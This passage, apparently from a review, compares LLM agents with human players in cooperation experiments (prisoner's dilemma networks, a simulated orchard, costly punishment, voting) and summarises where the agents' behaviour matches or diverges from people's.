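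The original prompt had not told the agents what goal to pursue. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's "own final cash payoff" mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini's fell from 19.9 to 1.4. Both still paid about 20 units at 10% risk, which a very cautious player might do but the human groups did not. Only GPT-5.6 Luna's payments clearly rose with risk, as the human groups' did, from 7.7 units at 10% risk to 20.1 at 90%.

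When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly recognised whether paying or keeping was worth more at a given risk, but in the game they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk.

### Groups that match and individuals that don't

Agents can match the average level of human cooperation even when they behave quite differently from people individually. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, recreated a large human prisoner's dilemma experiment on two networks. One was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Each round, a player chose one action for all neighbours. The prompts called the actions "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

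Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with the Llama 4 model whose average cooperation came closest to the human data, so the selection itself accounts for some of the agreement. The model also reproduced the human experiment's early fall in cooperation, the stable level that followed, and the finding that the type of network made little difference.

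Individual agents matched individual people less well. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. Agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The spreads were closer on the uneven network (16 points for people and 15 for agents), perhaps because agents there had different numbers of neighbours. But even there, simulated players who all cooperated at random with the same probability came closer to the human distribution than the agents did.

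Agents also reacted to their neighbours differently than people did. After an agent on the grid cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from the human figure by 39 percentage points on average. After an agent defected, its chance of cooperating changed with the number of cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction to people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human data but didn't correct these reactions.

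An institution tested on agents may work differently on people, even if both groups cooperate at the same average rate beforehand. Suppose two populations of 100 players each cooperate 40% of the time on average. In one, 40 players always cooperate and 60 never do. In the other, every player cooperates in 40% of rounds. If a new rule expels the 20 least cooperative players, cooperation rises to 50% in the first population, since 40 of the remaining 80 always cooperate, but stays at about 40% in the second.

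Reactions to neighbours matter in the same way, because a rule that persuades a few players to cooperate can spread among people who respond by cooperating but fail among agents that respond by defecting.

A similar mismatch appears in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much as people did (18.7 tokens on average, against 18.3). But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Removing rewards might therefore affect these agents far more than people.

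### Talk in an orchard and in a laboratory

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in the same simulated orchard. Apples regrow faster when more remain on a tree, and a tree disappears once someone takes its last apple. A program that harvests without restraint plays alongside each group, and random shocks remove more apples. The researchers measured how well each group preserved apples and trees, shared the harvest and recovered from shocks.

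People did better than agents, both with and without talk. Talk helped the agents noticeably but the people only a little, probably because the people already managed well without it. The agents usually stripped the orchard within 250 steps. In a harsher version that only people played, the people still had about 60% of the trees after 1,000 steps.

The comparison isn't wholly fair to the agents. People saw the orchard on a screen and talked aloud, whereas the agents read a text description and wrote messages. An agent might take the last apple because it misunderstood the scene rather than out of greed. Messages that shared information were the most common kind in both groups and agreements were rare, so agents may have benefited from talking mainly because they learned what they couldn't see. The agents also ran on GPT-4, which is several generations old.

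Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, paired people with GPT-5.2 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas for real money. A chat before the first round raised the people's cooperation from 49% to 84%. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten even without a chat, so a chat could do little to raise that rate. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though this gap was no longer clear in the last three games.

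### The results side by side

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) recreates a costly-signaling experiment in which people trusted those who had paid to punish selfishness. Agents without personas punished every time, so punishing couldn't distinguish one agent from another. After the researchers added personas and adjusted the agents' design, agents sent 22% more money to punishers. The researchers made these changes to reproduce the human result, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. The model's new predictions about public and private punishment have not yet been tested with people.

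The table sets the main results beside one another. A matched comparison is one in which people and agents face essentially the same game.

| | People | Agents | Matched comparison? | Paid people and unpaid agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Balliet: written messages raise average cooperation by 0.46 standard deviations | Seyedin and colleagues: public messages raise cooperation from 59% to 92% | Not for these two; Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues have one, in which talk helps agents more | Yes for most of the laboratory studies; payment not stated in the orchard study |
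| Symbolic sanctions | Masclet and colleagues: free disapproval points raise contributions from 6.6 to 9.0 tokens, and work less well than fines over time | Zhu and colleagues: gossip raises giving, but later donors can act on it | None known | Yes, in different games |
| Costly punishment | Fehr and Gächter: contributions rise from 7.5 to 17.0 tokens in fixed groups | Bin Tareaf: last-round contributions fall in four of nine models | Yes, with somewhat different fines | Yes |
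| Votes | Kroll and colleagues: a non-binding vote has little effect without punishment | Gupta and colleagues: villages with a voted policy last 27.1 rounds, against 16.2 without | None known | Yes, in different games |
| Costly signals | Jordan and colleagues: people trust punishers more | *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*: agents send punishers 22% more | Yes, after adjustments to the agents | Yes |

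People and agents differ most in the row on costly punishment, which raised people's contributions but lowered the agents'. The agents may have responded differently because, unlike the people, they were not paid, or because of how language models make choices. Testing people who play the same game for points that buy nothing could separate these explanations. If punishment also raised their contributions, the lack of pay would not explain why it lowered the agents'.
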